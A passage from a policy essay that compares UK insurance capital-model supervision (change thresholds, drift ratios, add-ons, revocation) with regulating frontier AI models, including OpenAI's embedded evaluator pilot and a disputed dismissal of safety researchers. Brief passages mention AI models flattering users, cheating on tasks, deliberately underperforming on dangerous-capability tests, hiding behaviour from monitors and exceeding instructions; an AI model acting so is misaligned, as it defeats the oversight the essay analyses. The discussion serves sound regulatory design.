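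OpenAI has begun a version of the embedded design. On November 16, it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

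### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before that announcement, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it hasn't published its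 evidence.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

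Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

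Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing the same information again, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could also be partly true, if Korbak broke a rule while doing work OpenAI had asked him to do.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. The November agreement shows that OpenAI hadn't done so by then. They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak openly, which is harder to check because staff who keep quiet leave no record. Embedded assessors depend on conversations with staff, so they could become much less useful even if they kept all their formal access.

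### What protection a validator needs

The PRA's rules on internal models would have settled little of this dispute, because they protect validators from the builders' influence but don't cover dismissal. Whistleblowing law may protect an employee who reports wrongdoing, but a validator usually reports something less dramatic, such as a correlation that looks too low, and may find it hard to prove that they were dismissed for it.

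A validator needs a way to reach the board without going through managers whom the findings might embarrass, and pay that doesn't depend on the result. Outside evaluators also need protection from lawsuits over tests that the developer has agreed to. Charnock and colleagues recommend writing that protection into the contract and preserving any legal whistleblowing rights. They would also limit evaluators' freedom to take jobs with developers they have assessed, as banking and auditing rules do.

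Those measures protect the evaluator better than they protect the employee who answers the evaluator's questions. If OpenAI dislikes a METR report, its author still works for METR, but Korbak worked for OpenAI itself. A regulator that relies on outside assessors should also protect the developer's staff who deal with them, starting with written rules on what those staff may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such rules in their letter. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could show which rule someone had broken.

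A developer must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But if it dismisses a validator, or an employee responsible for dealing with validators, a rule could require it to give the board and the regulator its reasons and evidence within a week. The regulator could then interview the person privately and ask which findings were unresolved when they left. A developer with a good reason would lose very little by having to justify the dismissal to a regulator that had also heard the dismissed person's account.

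## Approving changes and watching for drift

Supervisors approve a capital model as it stands on a particular day, but insurers keep changing theirs. They add products, correct errors and revise assumptions, and after a few years the approved model can become one that nobody outside the firm has reviewed. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore controls these changes. It also monitors whether the solvency capital requirement keeps up with the insurer's risks.

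### Major and minor changes

An insurer's application must include a model change policy that defines which changes to the capital model are major and which are minor. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules, the insurer can change the model only in line with this policy. Before making a major change, it must get permission through much the same procedure as for the original approval. It can make minor changes without permission, but it must report both kinds every quarter and explain each change.

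The insurer also needs permission to change the policy. Otherwise it could raise the threshold for a major change and then classify a very large change as minor. The only lasting exception is for administrative edits, such as a new logo or job title. The Prudential Regulation Authority recognised that insurers might be tempted to use this exception for more substantial edits, so it excludes anything that affects the policy's scope or outcome.

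Each insurer proposes its own definition of a "major" change and must justify it, preferably with examples of past changes that would have counted. According to the PRA, most insurers use a percentage change in the total SCR. The PRA doesn't set the percentage, but it prefers policies that also have thresholds for individual risks.

The earlier example shows why. An insurer needs 100 for market risk and 80 for underwriting risk, which combine to 142.8. If it cuts the underwriting figure by 10%, to 72, the total falls to 137.1, a drop of 4.0%. With a 5% threshold on the total SCR, the insurer could therefore cut the capital for a major risk by a tenth without approval. A separate threshold of, say, 7.5% for each risk would make that change subject to approval.

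Some changes should count as major regardless of their effect on the SCR. The PRA gives the example of a fundamental change in method or in a key expert judgement about a risk. A new storm model might produce almost the same figure as the old one this year, but a very different one after the insurer expands into Florida. A model change policy can treat a change as major if someone above a certain rank must sign it off. This rule relies on the insurer's own view of what matters. The policy can also set lower thresholds for parts of the capital model that rely heavily on judgement or have known weaknesses.

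### Adding up the small changes

An insurer can easily avoid a threshold for single changes by making several small ones, so the policy must also say when minor changes together become major. The PRA suggests adding up the absolute values of their effects on the SCR, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out, unless the insurer can show why two changes should offset each other.

Suppose an insurer with a 5% threshold makes three changes in a year:

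| Change to the SCR | Net total | Total of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0% | −2.0% | 2.0% |
| +1.5% | −0.5% | 3.5% |
| −1.8% | −2.3% | 5.3% |

The net effect is less than half the threshold, but the absolute total exceeds it, so the insurer needs permission even though one of the changes raised the requirement. That increase may not always offset the two cuts. If it came from floods and the cuts came from bonds, it would disappear when the insurer stopped selling flood cover, and the cuts would remain.

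Without a rule like this, an insurer could make ten cuts of 2% and lower its SCR by about 18%, from £200m to £163m, without making a major change. With the rule, the third cut takes the total to 6% and the insurer has to apply for approval.

The rule has a gap, though, because the count resets to zero at the end of an annual cycle, or when the PRA receives an application for a major change that it later grants. An insurer that cut its SCR by 4.9% every year would never reach the threshold, and after five years its requirement would be 22% lower. The PRA would see the cuts in the quarterly reports. It can argue that a change labelled minor is major, and it encourages insurers to discuss the total before resetting the count. But the threshold would not force the insurer to apply, so this relies on a supervisor noticing the cuts and objecting.

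### One application a year

In its 2023 draft policy, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said it intended to consider no more than one model change application per insurer per year. The revisions it listed after the consultation did not affect this plan. An insurer can include several changes in one application, and the PRA accepts that business or market conditions may sometimes require a second application in the same year.

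Until the PRA decides, the insurer keeps calculating its SCR with the approved version. It gets no early benefit from applying and has to plan for a refusal. It can still make minor changes in the meantime.

However, the old version can be the wrong one to use. If an insurer whose capital model has never included earthquakes buys a competitor that covers them, the approved version will be out of date the day the deal closes. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects the insurer to consider in advance whether a decision on the model change is realistic by then. If it isn't, the insurer and the PRA discuss how to calculate the solvency capital requirement in the meantime, and the PRA may require extra capital.

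The application also has to explain why the insurer chose these changes over other possible improvements. In April 2016, Chris Moulder, then the PRA's director of general insurance, worried that firms would concentrate on the parts of their capital models that were too cautious. The law firm Cooley quoted him as saying that requirements would then "trend inappropriately downwards".

Honest corrections can do this too. Suppose a capital model gives the right SCR of £100m because its ten errors cancel out, with five each adding £2m and five each subtracting £2m. The insurer finds and fixes the five that add. Every correction is right, and an expert who examined them one at a time would approve them all, but the SCR is now £90m, which is 10% too low. The supervisor can catch this only by asking about the errors the insurer didn't fix, or by looking at the total.

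### Comparing the SCR with simpler measures

The PRA defines model drift as the risk that the SCR from a capital model reflects the insurer's risks less well over time. To look for it, supervisors compare the SCR with simpler measures of the insurer's size and risk, including the standard formula's SCR, premiums net of reinsurance, and the best estimate of what the insurer owes its customers. Another is the separate minimum capital requirement, calculated without its usual upper and lower limits. Those limits are percentages of the SCR, so including them would mean partly comparing the SCR with itself.

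Suppose that when the PRA approved an insurer's capital model, its SCR was £200m, its standard-formula figure was £250m and its premiums were £400m. Four years later, the figures are £195m, £300m and £480m. The SCR has fallen from 80% of the standard formula to 65%, and from 50% of premiums to 41%, though a list of changes might look harmless because the SCR itself has barely moved. The insurer may have moved into safer business that the standard formula treats too harshly, or its capital model may no longer reflect its risks properly. The supervisor can't tell which from the ratios alone, but they are a reason to ask.

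In September 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority stopped requiring life insurers with capital models to submit their standard formula figure every year. It made the change because the figure may be less effective at detecting drift for these insurers, according to its *Closing liquidity reporting gaps and streamlining Standard Formula reporting* (2025). Insurers with a material amount of non-life business still report the figure for that business.

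That saving seems reasonable, but it leaves the supervisor with fewer independent views of life insurers. The PRA says it may use different tools for life and general insurance, and may change them as it gets better information, including from its ongoing reviews of capital models.

### The early warning indicators

The PRA had first proposed "early warning indicators", in a letter to insurers on May 23, 2013, that would show when an SCR might have fallen below the 1-in-200 standard. For most life insurance, the warning level was three times the minimum capital requirement before its limits were applied. That minimum was mostly calculated as a percentage of the insurer's liabilities, between 0.7% and 2.1% depending on the type of business.

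Milliman's *Early warning or false alarm?* (2013) tested this on a hypothetical life insurer with £8.6bn of liabilities. Milliman, a consultancy that works for insurers, recalculated the insurer's SCR for each week from 2008 to 2012. It first checked that the SCR was reasonable by scaling it to one week and counting the breaches. The expected number over 261 weeks was 1.3, and there were two. This is weak evidence, since a quite inaccurate capital model could also have had two breaches, but it gave no reason to think the SCR was too low.

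The SCR stayed above the warning level except in the first quarter of 2009, when it fell to 285% of the minimum. During the financial crisis, investors demanded much higher yields on risky bonds, which made the insurer's bonds less sensitive to further increases and so lowered its SCR. Meanwhile, falling interest rates raised the value of its liabilities, which raised the warning level. The indicator was based only on liabilities, so it couldn't reflect changes in the insurer's investments.

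Milliman was more worried that the warning level would become a minimum SCR in practice. An insurer that matched its investments more closely to its liabilities would be safer and deserve a lower SCR, but might not get one. The minimum would also constrain insurers most in a crisis. In one week of January 2009, the invented insurer's own funds fell by £53m. Its SCR fell by £23m, which offset part of that loss, but the warning level fell by only £10m. An insurer held to that level might have had to sell investments in a collapsing market.

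The PRA had once seemed to suggest that a breach would automatically lead to extra capital. According to Cooley, many commentators argued that this was probably unlawful because the Solvency II directive set a common standard and didn't let national supervisors add stricter rules. By 2016, the PRA was instead proposing drift ratios, where a worsening ratio could lead to a review but not to an automatic penalty. Cooley thought the PRA had taken the criticism at least partly into account. The PRA published the new approach that October (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2016).

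Britain has since left the EU, so the directive no longer prevents an automatic trigger. But Milliman's objection still applies, because a ratio simple enough to be hard to manipulate will also be too simple to tell a bad capital model from an unusual market.

Under the 2016 proposal, as Cooley described it, the PRA would restart the ratios after each major change or change in the insurer's risks. That stops an approved change from looking like drift. But if the PRA approves five changes over ten years and each lowers the ratio by three percentage points, no single series will show the 15-point fall. A supervisor should probably keep the original series running as well.

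### JPMorgan's new risk model

The best-known case of a convenient model change comes from a bank. In 2012, London traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2bn on credit derivatives. One of them became known as the "London Whale" for the size of his positions. The figures here come from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

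The bank limited its traders' risk with value at risk, the same kind of measure as the SCR but over one day instead of one year. In January 2012, the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its $125m limit for four days. At the end of that month, the office switched to a new risk model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132m to $66m. The traders kept adding to their positions. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

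Any plausible threshold would have classed a 50% cut as major. But JPMorgan didn't hide the change. Its staff argued that the old model overstated the risk. An insurer would say the same about a cautious assumption, and would sometimes be right. The bank's own model reviewers approved the new model, although it relied on staff entering data into spreadsheets by hand. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, heard about both the breach and the new model and didn't follow up at the time. So requiring the regulator's permission might not have stopped the change if the regulator had given an application as little attention.

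Keeping the old model in use until a decision on the new one would probably have helped more. The traders would have stayed over the limit during the review, so they would have had to sell some positions or openly ask for a higher limit.

A drift ratio would have helped too. The credit portfolio grew from $51bn to $157bn in the first three months of 2012, while the office's reported risk halved. A supervisor didn't need to understand either risk model to see that this was odd. The comparison with insurance is limited because a trading desk can triple its positions in weeks and most insurers can't, but an AI developer can change its product as quickly as a trader can change positions.

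### What can change in an AI model

An AI model can start to behave differently without getting a new name, and some of the changes that matter don't touch the AI model itself:

| What changes | Example | Why earlier results may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training | An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it flatter users excessively |
| Tools and prompts | Internet access or a new standing instruction | One added line sharply cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on a task |
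| Safeguards | A looser filter | Users get answers that the developer assumed they wouldn't |
| The evaluation | A new rule for counting refusals | The rule decided whether Astra reached the tacit-knowledge threshold |
| The safety framework | A higher capability threshold | The same score now leads to weaker safeguards |

A change policy for AI should cover all five. If the policy covered only the weights, a developer could give an agent the company's passwords and still describe the agent as the version it had tested.

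Changes to an evaluation need particular care because they can be mistaken for changes in the AI model. If a developer releases a new version of the model and a new test on the same day and the score falls, nobody can tell which caused the drop. The developer should run the old test on the new version at least once, just as an insurer compares a revised capital model with the approved one.

### Who decides what is material

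The EU's code of practice has something like a list of triggers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers who have signed the code must re-evaluate a model after certain changes in the computing power used to train or run it, or in what it can access. They must also update their report to the AI Office when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. These triggers are sensible, and they depend on events rather than fixed dates.

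But the developer decides whether a change is material. It must act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for safety. California and New York leave even more to the developer. Their laws require a large developer to state in its framework how it decides that an AI model has changed enough to need new disclosures, so one developer's criteria can be much looser than another's.

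Kwon and Casper give the example of an AI model that a company assesses in January and uses internally. In February, the company trains it further every day and connects it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each step immaterial, it never had to tell anyone. The quarterly summary that California requires might mention the result but doesn't have to include the test data.

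Insurers and AI developers can both propose their own thresholds for changes, but an insurer needs its supervisor to agree to them. An insurer also has to add up its small changes and report minor changes as well as major ones. A developer under the EU code mostly reports the changes it thinks matter, so a regulator that wants to challenge that judgement needs a list of the changes the developer left out.

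Adding up changes would need some adjustment for AI. Suppose an AI model scores 40% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 50%, and each monthly update adds two points. If the developer ignores changes of less than five points, the model will reach the threshold in five months without a new evaluation. If the developer adds the changes up, they will total six points after the third update, and it will have to evaluate the model again at 46%.

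Test scores are noisier than an SCR, though. With 100 fresh questions each time, two scores of the same AI model at this level will differ by about 5.5 points on average. Adding up absolute changes would therefore trigger a review almost every month by chance alone. Comparing each version with the last one the developer fully evaluated, and using more questions, would work better. With 2,000 questions, the average difference due to chance falls to about 1.2 points. The developer should make this comparison separately for each dangerous ability, so that a fall in one can't hide a rise in another.

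Internal use raises a problem that score thresholds can't solve. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI model can gradually go from being an experiment to something the company depends on, without any moment that counts as deployment. It can also split into several variants that each develop differently. Insurers have this problem less often because the law requires them to calculate a single SCR. For AI, new permissions could be what makes a change major. For example, the first time a model can change the company's live systems or start a training run without approval, the change would count as major whatever the model scored.

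### Rewriting the safety framework

An insurer can't loosen its change policy without permission, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a more conditional one.

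Some revisions strengthen a framework, as when Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own in September 2025. The companies that loosened theirs also gave reasons. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, and Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the field to less careful ones. Anthropic may well be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would make the same argument.

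California requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, according to Kwon and Casper, and New York's law has the same rule. Readers can therefore compare the versions. But California's main sanction is for breaking the framework, so a developer that expects to break a promise can first remove it from the framework.

Developers could still change their frameworks under a permission rule. The developer would explain the change and keep following the old version until the regulator answered, as JPMorgan's traders should have done with their limit. Until the end of 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority expected an insurer that wanted new thresholds to back-test the new policy. It would be useful for a developer to do the same, by applying its proposed framework to its last five AI models and reporting which of them would have had weaker safeguards.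 If none would, the change is probably harmless. If Astra would have dropped from Critical to High, the regulator would know that before deciding whether to approve the change.

### Monthly releases

If a developer released a new version every month, the PRA's timetable would normally allow only one of the twelve to include a major change. No developer would accept that for ordinary updates, and it would be hard to justify. The annual limit and the six-month review would have to be dropped, except perhaps for changes to the framework or the change policy, which should be rare anyway.

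The rule about keeping the old version would transfer surprisingly well to AI. An insurer's old capital model may not fit a business the insurer has just bought, but a developer can usually keep offering last month's AI model for another few weeks. Its customers would miss some improvements and its competitors may get ahead, but stopping the service would be much worse.

Urgent repairs should be exempt from prior approval. OpenAI, for example, should not have had to wait for permission to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer should always be free to go back to a version it has already evaluated. It should also be able to tighten a safeguard at once and report the change afterwards, although the regulator would have to check that the new safeguard was tighter.

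Quarterly reports would come too late, since a developer could release three versions between them. Developers could instead send the list of changes with each release. They already keep detailed records of changes to their software, so this shouldn't take much extra work. The count of small changes should return to zero only after a full evaluation. Resetting it every year is what lets an insurer take 4.9% off its solvency capital requirement (SCR) annually.

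A regulator could also look for drift by running the same secret tests on every release and comparing dangerous abilities with general ones. Suppose an AI model's score in ordinary biology rises from 60% to 80% over a year while its score on a test of dangerous biology stays at 45%. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, the test may have stopped working, or the AI model may be doing badly on purpose. Given Milliman's example of an invented insurer, the regulator shouldn't halt a release automatically because of a ratio like this, but it should require the developer to explain the difference before releasing the next version.

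## Capital add-ons, revocation and the fallback rule

Withdrawing permission to use a capital model is the most disruptive way for a supervisor to respond to a fault in it, so the PRA has a series of milder responses to try first.

### From a small adjustment to revocation

The mildest response is for an insurer that knows its capital model understates a risk to add an amount to the result. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) calls this a "model limitation adjustment". Insurers had long made these adjustments informally and in different ways, which made their results hard for the PRA to interpret. The PRA's *PS2/24* (2024), the policy statement that settled the present UK rules, therefore brought the adjustments under the insurer's model change policy.

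An adjustment should nearly always raise the SCR. Twelve respondents to the consultation also wanted to use adjustments to lower it, for example when an insurer signs a reinsurance treaty too close to the year end to include it in the capital model. The PRA allowed for rare exceptions but rejected that example. An insurer can correct its SCR upward at once, but normally has to change the capital model before it can correct the SCR downward.

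The PRA can also restrict the insurer's business or its use of the model. Suppose a model's method for infrastructure loans is crude but good enough while those loans are under 5% of the insurer's investments. The PRA can approve the model on condition that they stay below 5%. Some respondents complained that such limits would hold back investment. The PRA replied that it would have had to reject the model under the old rules, whereas the limit lets the insurer make some of these loans while it improves its method.

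If the fault makes the SCR too low, the PRA can impose a capital add-on. For more serious faults, it can remove the defective part of the capital model, so that the insurer uses the standard formula for those risks, or revoke permission altogether. The PRA can take any of these steps without an application from the insurer. An insurer can't ignore an add-on, because the add-on becomes part of its SCR.

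### Approving a capital model with a known fault

The milder measures are mostly for what the PRA calls a "residual model limitation". This is a fault that stops a capital model from meeting all the rules in every situation where the insurer will use it, but doesn't amount to a significant breach. For example, an insurer that has just started to cover a new risk may have a sensible method but too little data to meet the rules on data.

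Under the old all-or-nothing rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority didn't let a general loading make up for a model's failure to meet a standard. It now asks, among other things, whether approval with a safeguard would be better than refusal. If a capital model estimates nine risks well and a tenth badly, refusing it would replace nine good estimates with cruder ones to fix the bad one.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects most safeguards to be temporary and wants a plan to repair every fault. One respondent asked why a plan was needed if the extra capital already covered the problem. The PRA answered that some faults would last longer than others but all of them needed one. A stronger reason is that the add-on is itself an estimate of something the insurer can't yet model properly, and it may become wrong as the business grows. The PRA did accept in its 2023 draft that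 a safeguard might stay for a long time where further modelling would produce only "spurious accuracy".

Another respondent warned that the regime would lose its good reputation if large numbers of approved capital models fell short of the standards. The PRA replied that safeguards can't lower standards, because it uses them only to bring a model up to standard or to limit the effect of a breach. This is convincing for the amount of capital, which an add-on can correct, but less so for a rule about data quality, because the PRA may have to waive that rule while the safeguard is in place, and the data don't get any better.

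### How large an add-on should be

The basic calculation is simple:

add-on = SCR with the fault corrected − SCR as the insurer calculated it

The PRA compares the result with the insurer's own SCR. If it is 15% or more, the PRA expects to treat the fault as significant. Between 10% and 15%, it expects to do the same unless there is strong evidence against it, and below 10% it looks at the circumstances. An insurer's add-ons for residual limitations should total less than 10% of its SCR.

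The insurer that assumed no correlation between its market and underwriting risks calculated an SCR of 128.1. If the PRA thinks the correlation should be 0.15, the SCR should be 137.1, and the PRA can approve the capital model with an add-on of 9.0, or 7%. If it thinks the correlation should be 0.25, the gap is 14.7, or 11.5%. The PRA would then probably call the fault significant, and it doesn't approve a capital model with a significant fault, even with an add-on. The insurer would have to change its assumption or stay on the standard formula.

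An insurer can't usually offset one fault against another. If its model sets capital £8m too low for floods and £5m too high for shares, the add-on will normally be £8m. The PRA can also set an add-on as a percentage, so that it grows with the business. A fixed amount would cover only half the shortfall if the insurer doubled in size.

Sometimes the PRA doubts a capital model but can't work out the right answer. In exceptional cases it can then base the add-on on the standard formula:

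add-on = p × (standard formula SCR − capital model SCR)

Here p is a proportion that reflects how strong the PRA's doubts are and how badly the standard formula fits the insurer. The insurer whose SCR had drifted to £195m, against a standard formula figure of £300m, would get an add-on of £42m if p were 40%. If p were 100%, it would hold the same capital as if the PRA had revoked its permission. The PRA can therefore move an insurer towards the fallback in steps, without having to prove what the SCR should be.

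### Taking permission away

Under the 2023 draft, the PRA would consider removing part of a capital model if the insurer had failed to repair a fault, ignored a safeguard, or let the model become so out of date with its business that the standard formula might be more accurate. The insurer would first write a plan for the change, including how it would combine the standard formula's figures with those from the rest of its model.

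The PRA expects to revoke permission completely only in "exceptional circumstances", after considering every more targeted measure. One reason is probably that revocation can do harm. Suppose the insurer with the £195m SCR has own funds of £260m. If it lost permission, its requirement would immediately rise to £300m, leaving it £40m short although it hadn't lost any money. It might have to raise capital quickly or sell part of its business, and customers could reasonably wonder whether it was about to fail. This makes the threat of revocation hardest to carry out against an insurer with little spare capital, which may be the insurer that most needs that threat.

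Few refusals, revocations or forced reductions in scope are public in either the UK or the EU. Insurers can withdraw an application before the supervisor rejects it, and supervisors generally keep what they know about individual firms confidential. The public evidence is mostly anonymous. EIOPA's study of market risk, for example, mentions two unnamed insurers that held extra margins while they repaired their capital models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether supervisors seldom need to revoke permission or are reluctant to do so.

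### Keeping add-ons private

The public will not learn much from add-ons for residual limitations either. The PRA proposed that insurers disclose them and that it regularly publish figures on its use of safeguards, but it dropped both ideas after the consultation. An insurer can now spread such an add-on across the risk categories in its reports, so readers can't identify it. The PRA's regular report will cover only add-ons for significant faults. The PRA also plans a separate report on safeguards in 2027, with figures that don't identify individual insurers.

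The PRA argued that disclosure might reveal how a capital model works, or move an insurer's share price over a minor fault. Disclosure might also hurt small insurers, which have less money for modelling and so are more likely to need safeguards. The PRA admitted that secrecy weakens market discipline, but thought the effect would be small because these faults are minor by definition.

That is reasonable for any one insurer, but it means that until the 2027 report appears, nobody outside the PRA can say whether a few approved capital models across the industry depend on safeguards or most of them do. Respondents had asked the PRA how often it expected to use safeguards, and it said it couldn't predict this.

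An AI regulator would have less reason to be discreet. A capital add-on protects policyholders whether or not they know about it, but a hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records can protect itself better if it knows that the developer's tests of such agents have a recognised weakness.

### Why the threat works

Every step up to revocation depends on the standard formula, which usually requires more capital than an approved model, so few insurers would want to return to it. In the example, revocation would raise the insurer's capital requirement by £105m. If capital costs 10% a year, that is £10.5m a year, enough to make the insurer repair its model but not enough to close it down. The insurer knows the rule in advance and can calculate the cost itself.

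If an insurer's risks differ too much from those the standard formula assumes, the PRA can impose an add-on to the fallback figure too, or require the insurer to build a capital model. Without these powers, an insurer with unusual and dangerous business could choose never to model it.

### Two regulators that changed their minds

The capital test that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, applies to insurers has been in force since 2011. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* describes the test's principles as equivalent to those of Solvency II. According to Risk.net's *Swiss regulator to limit insurer internal model use*, FINMA first encouraged insurers to use their own capital models, then decided to limit them because it had underestimated the resources needed to review them. By 2018, the date of FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test*, FINMA's standard model was the default. An insurer could use its own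 model only if the standard model couldn't accurately reflect its risks and FINMA approved.

FINMA reversed the default but didn't abolish insurers' capital models. Its reported reason was its own workload, not evidence that the models were wrong. A regulator with 36 evaluators, like the EU's AI Office, could face the same workload problem if it invited every developer to submit its own methods.

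The Basel Committee went further with banks. Under Basel II, a bank could use its own model to set capital for operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The model had to estimate a loss that only one year in 1,000 would exceed. Banks have few such losses to learn from, and their methods differed so much that supervisors found the results hard to compare. In its reforms of December 2017, the Committee removed these models and replaced them with one formula for all banks:

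capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

B depends on the bank's income, and L is 15 times its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. A bank with an income measure of €2bn has a B of €270m. If it has lost €18m a year on average, L is also €270m, so the logarithm equals 1 and the bank needs €270m of capital. If it has lost €36m a year, it needs about €335m. Regulators may leave out the loss record and require B alone, as the EU and the UK have decided to do.

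The Committee let banks keep their own models for many other risks, but it limited how much those models could reduce capital requirements. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement is based, can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes this "output floor" as a response to banks that had chosen favourable assumptions. Solvency II has no such floor. If it did, the insurer with the £195m SCR would need at least £217.5m.

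A floor has the great advantage that the supervisor doesn't have to find the fault in a model, but a bank whose risks really are low gets no credit for them below the floor. The decision to remove internal models completely for operational risk is relevant to AI because dangerous-capability tests have much the same weakness, with rare worst outcomes and little data.

### What an add-on for an AI model could be

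Extra capital can pay for a loss whatever caused it. AI safeguards are much less flexible. A filter on biology questions won't stop an AI model from breaking into computers, and a list of approved customers won't help if the model attacks its developer's own systems. A regulator would have to choose a measure that fits the fault in the evaluation:

| Response to an insurer | Equivalent for a developer | Example |
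|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own adjustment | A score adjusted for a known weakness in the test | OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers |
| Limit on business or model use | Fewer users, tools or permissions | OpenAI first gave Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group |
| Capital add-on | More monitoring, in proportion to the doubt | OpenAI added monitoring that can halt Astra's tasks |
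| Part of the capital model removed | The regulator disregards the tests for one danger and presumes that danger | No regulator has done this |
| Permission revoked | The regulator disregards all the developer's tests | No regulator has done this |

The examples all come from OpenAI's own decisions, so they show that such measures are practical, but not that a regulator could impose them.

Monitoring comes closest to a capital add-on because a regulator can, at least roughly, calculate how much is needed. Suppose an evaluation underestimates how often an agent causes harm by a factor of k. If a monitor stops a share m of those incidents, k(1 − m) times the predicted number will get through. To bring the total back down to the prediction, the monitor has to stop

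m = 1 − 1/k.

If an evaluation underestimates incidents by a factor of three, the monitor must stop two thirds of them to make up for the error. A monitor as weak as the one that caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors would make up for an underestimate of only about 12%. Protection may be even weaker than this formula implies, because an AI model that can hide a behaviour from its testers may also be able to hide it from the monitor.

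Limiting access to trusted customers helps more when the concern is misuse, because those customers are unlikely to ask for help making a weapon. It helps less when the concern is that the model might exceed its instructions, because the model could do that for a trusted customer too.

A delay reduces the danger only if people use the time, for example if the developer finishes a test or software companies repair flaws that the AI model has found. A regulator that orders a delay should specify what has to happen before it ends. Otherwise the developer may release the same AI model six weeks later with the same doubts unresolved.

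### Presuming a danger until tests rule it out

The nearest thing AI has to a standard formula is the presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer rules that out. Anthropic applied this presumption in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model had reached the capability threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had done so. It therefore added filters that check conversations for dangerous weapons questions, and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

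This was a good use of the presumption, partly because Anthropic already had the safeguards and they were narrow enough that most customers would hardly notice them. If a developer can't rule out a danger that nobody has built adequate safeguards against, the same presumption means it can't release the model. The standard formula never puts an insurer in that position, because it always produces an amount of capital that the insurer can at least try to raise.

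Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if safeguards were missing. According to Mehta, the February 2026 revision replaced that commitment with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic still compares its AI models with capability thresholds. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell below the higher weapons threshold. That judgement would satisfy a presumption rule only if the rule allowed that much uncertainty. No capable AI model would pass a rule that allowed none.

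A regulator could set the standard of proof as a number. Suppose an AI model counts as dangerous if its true success rate on a set of tasks is 50% or more, and the developer must be 95% confident that the rate is lower. If the model solves 20 of 50 tasks, the upper end of the range is about

0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 51%,

so the developer hasn't ruled the danger out. If it solves 80 of 200, the score is still 40%, but the upper end falls to about 46% and the model passes. The developer therefore has a reason to run more tests. If the regulator had to prove the danger instead, the developer would do better with fewer tests, because a small sample rarely proves anything.

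Adding more test tasks reduces only the error due to chance. If the AI model is failing on purpose, or the tasks don't resemble the real danger, 2,000 tasks could produce a very precise but wrong score. A presumption rule should therefore require the developer to address those problems separately before relying on the score.

The rule also needs a starting point, so that developers of simple products such as spelling checkers don't have to prove that their products can't design a virus. The presumption could begin when an AI model passes a threshold of computing power or clearly outperforms the last model its developer fully evaluated. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to computing thresholds would apply here too, so the second trigger is probably better for developers already at the frontier.

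### A proposal for safety buffers

Mehta would replace separate judgements like these with "AI safety buffers" modelled on bank capital. The riskier an AI model is and the less its developer knows about it, the more safeguards the developer must apply. The proposal covers AI models that developers use inside their own companies and begins as a voluntary scheme. Three measures determine the buffer:

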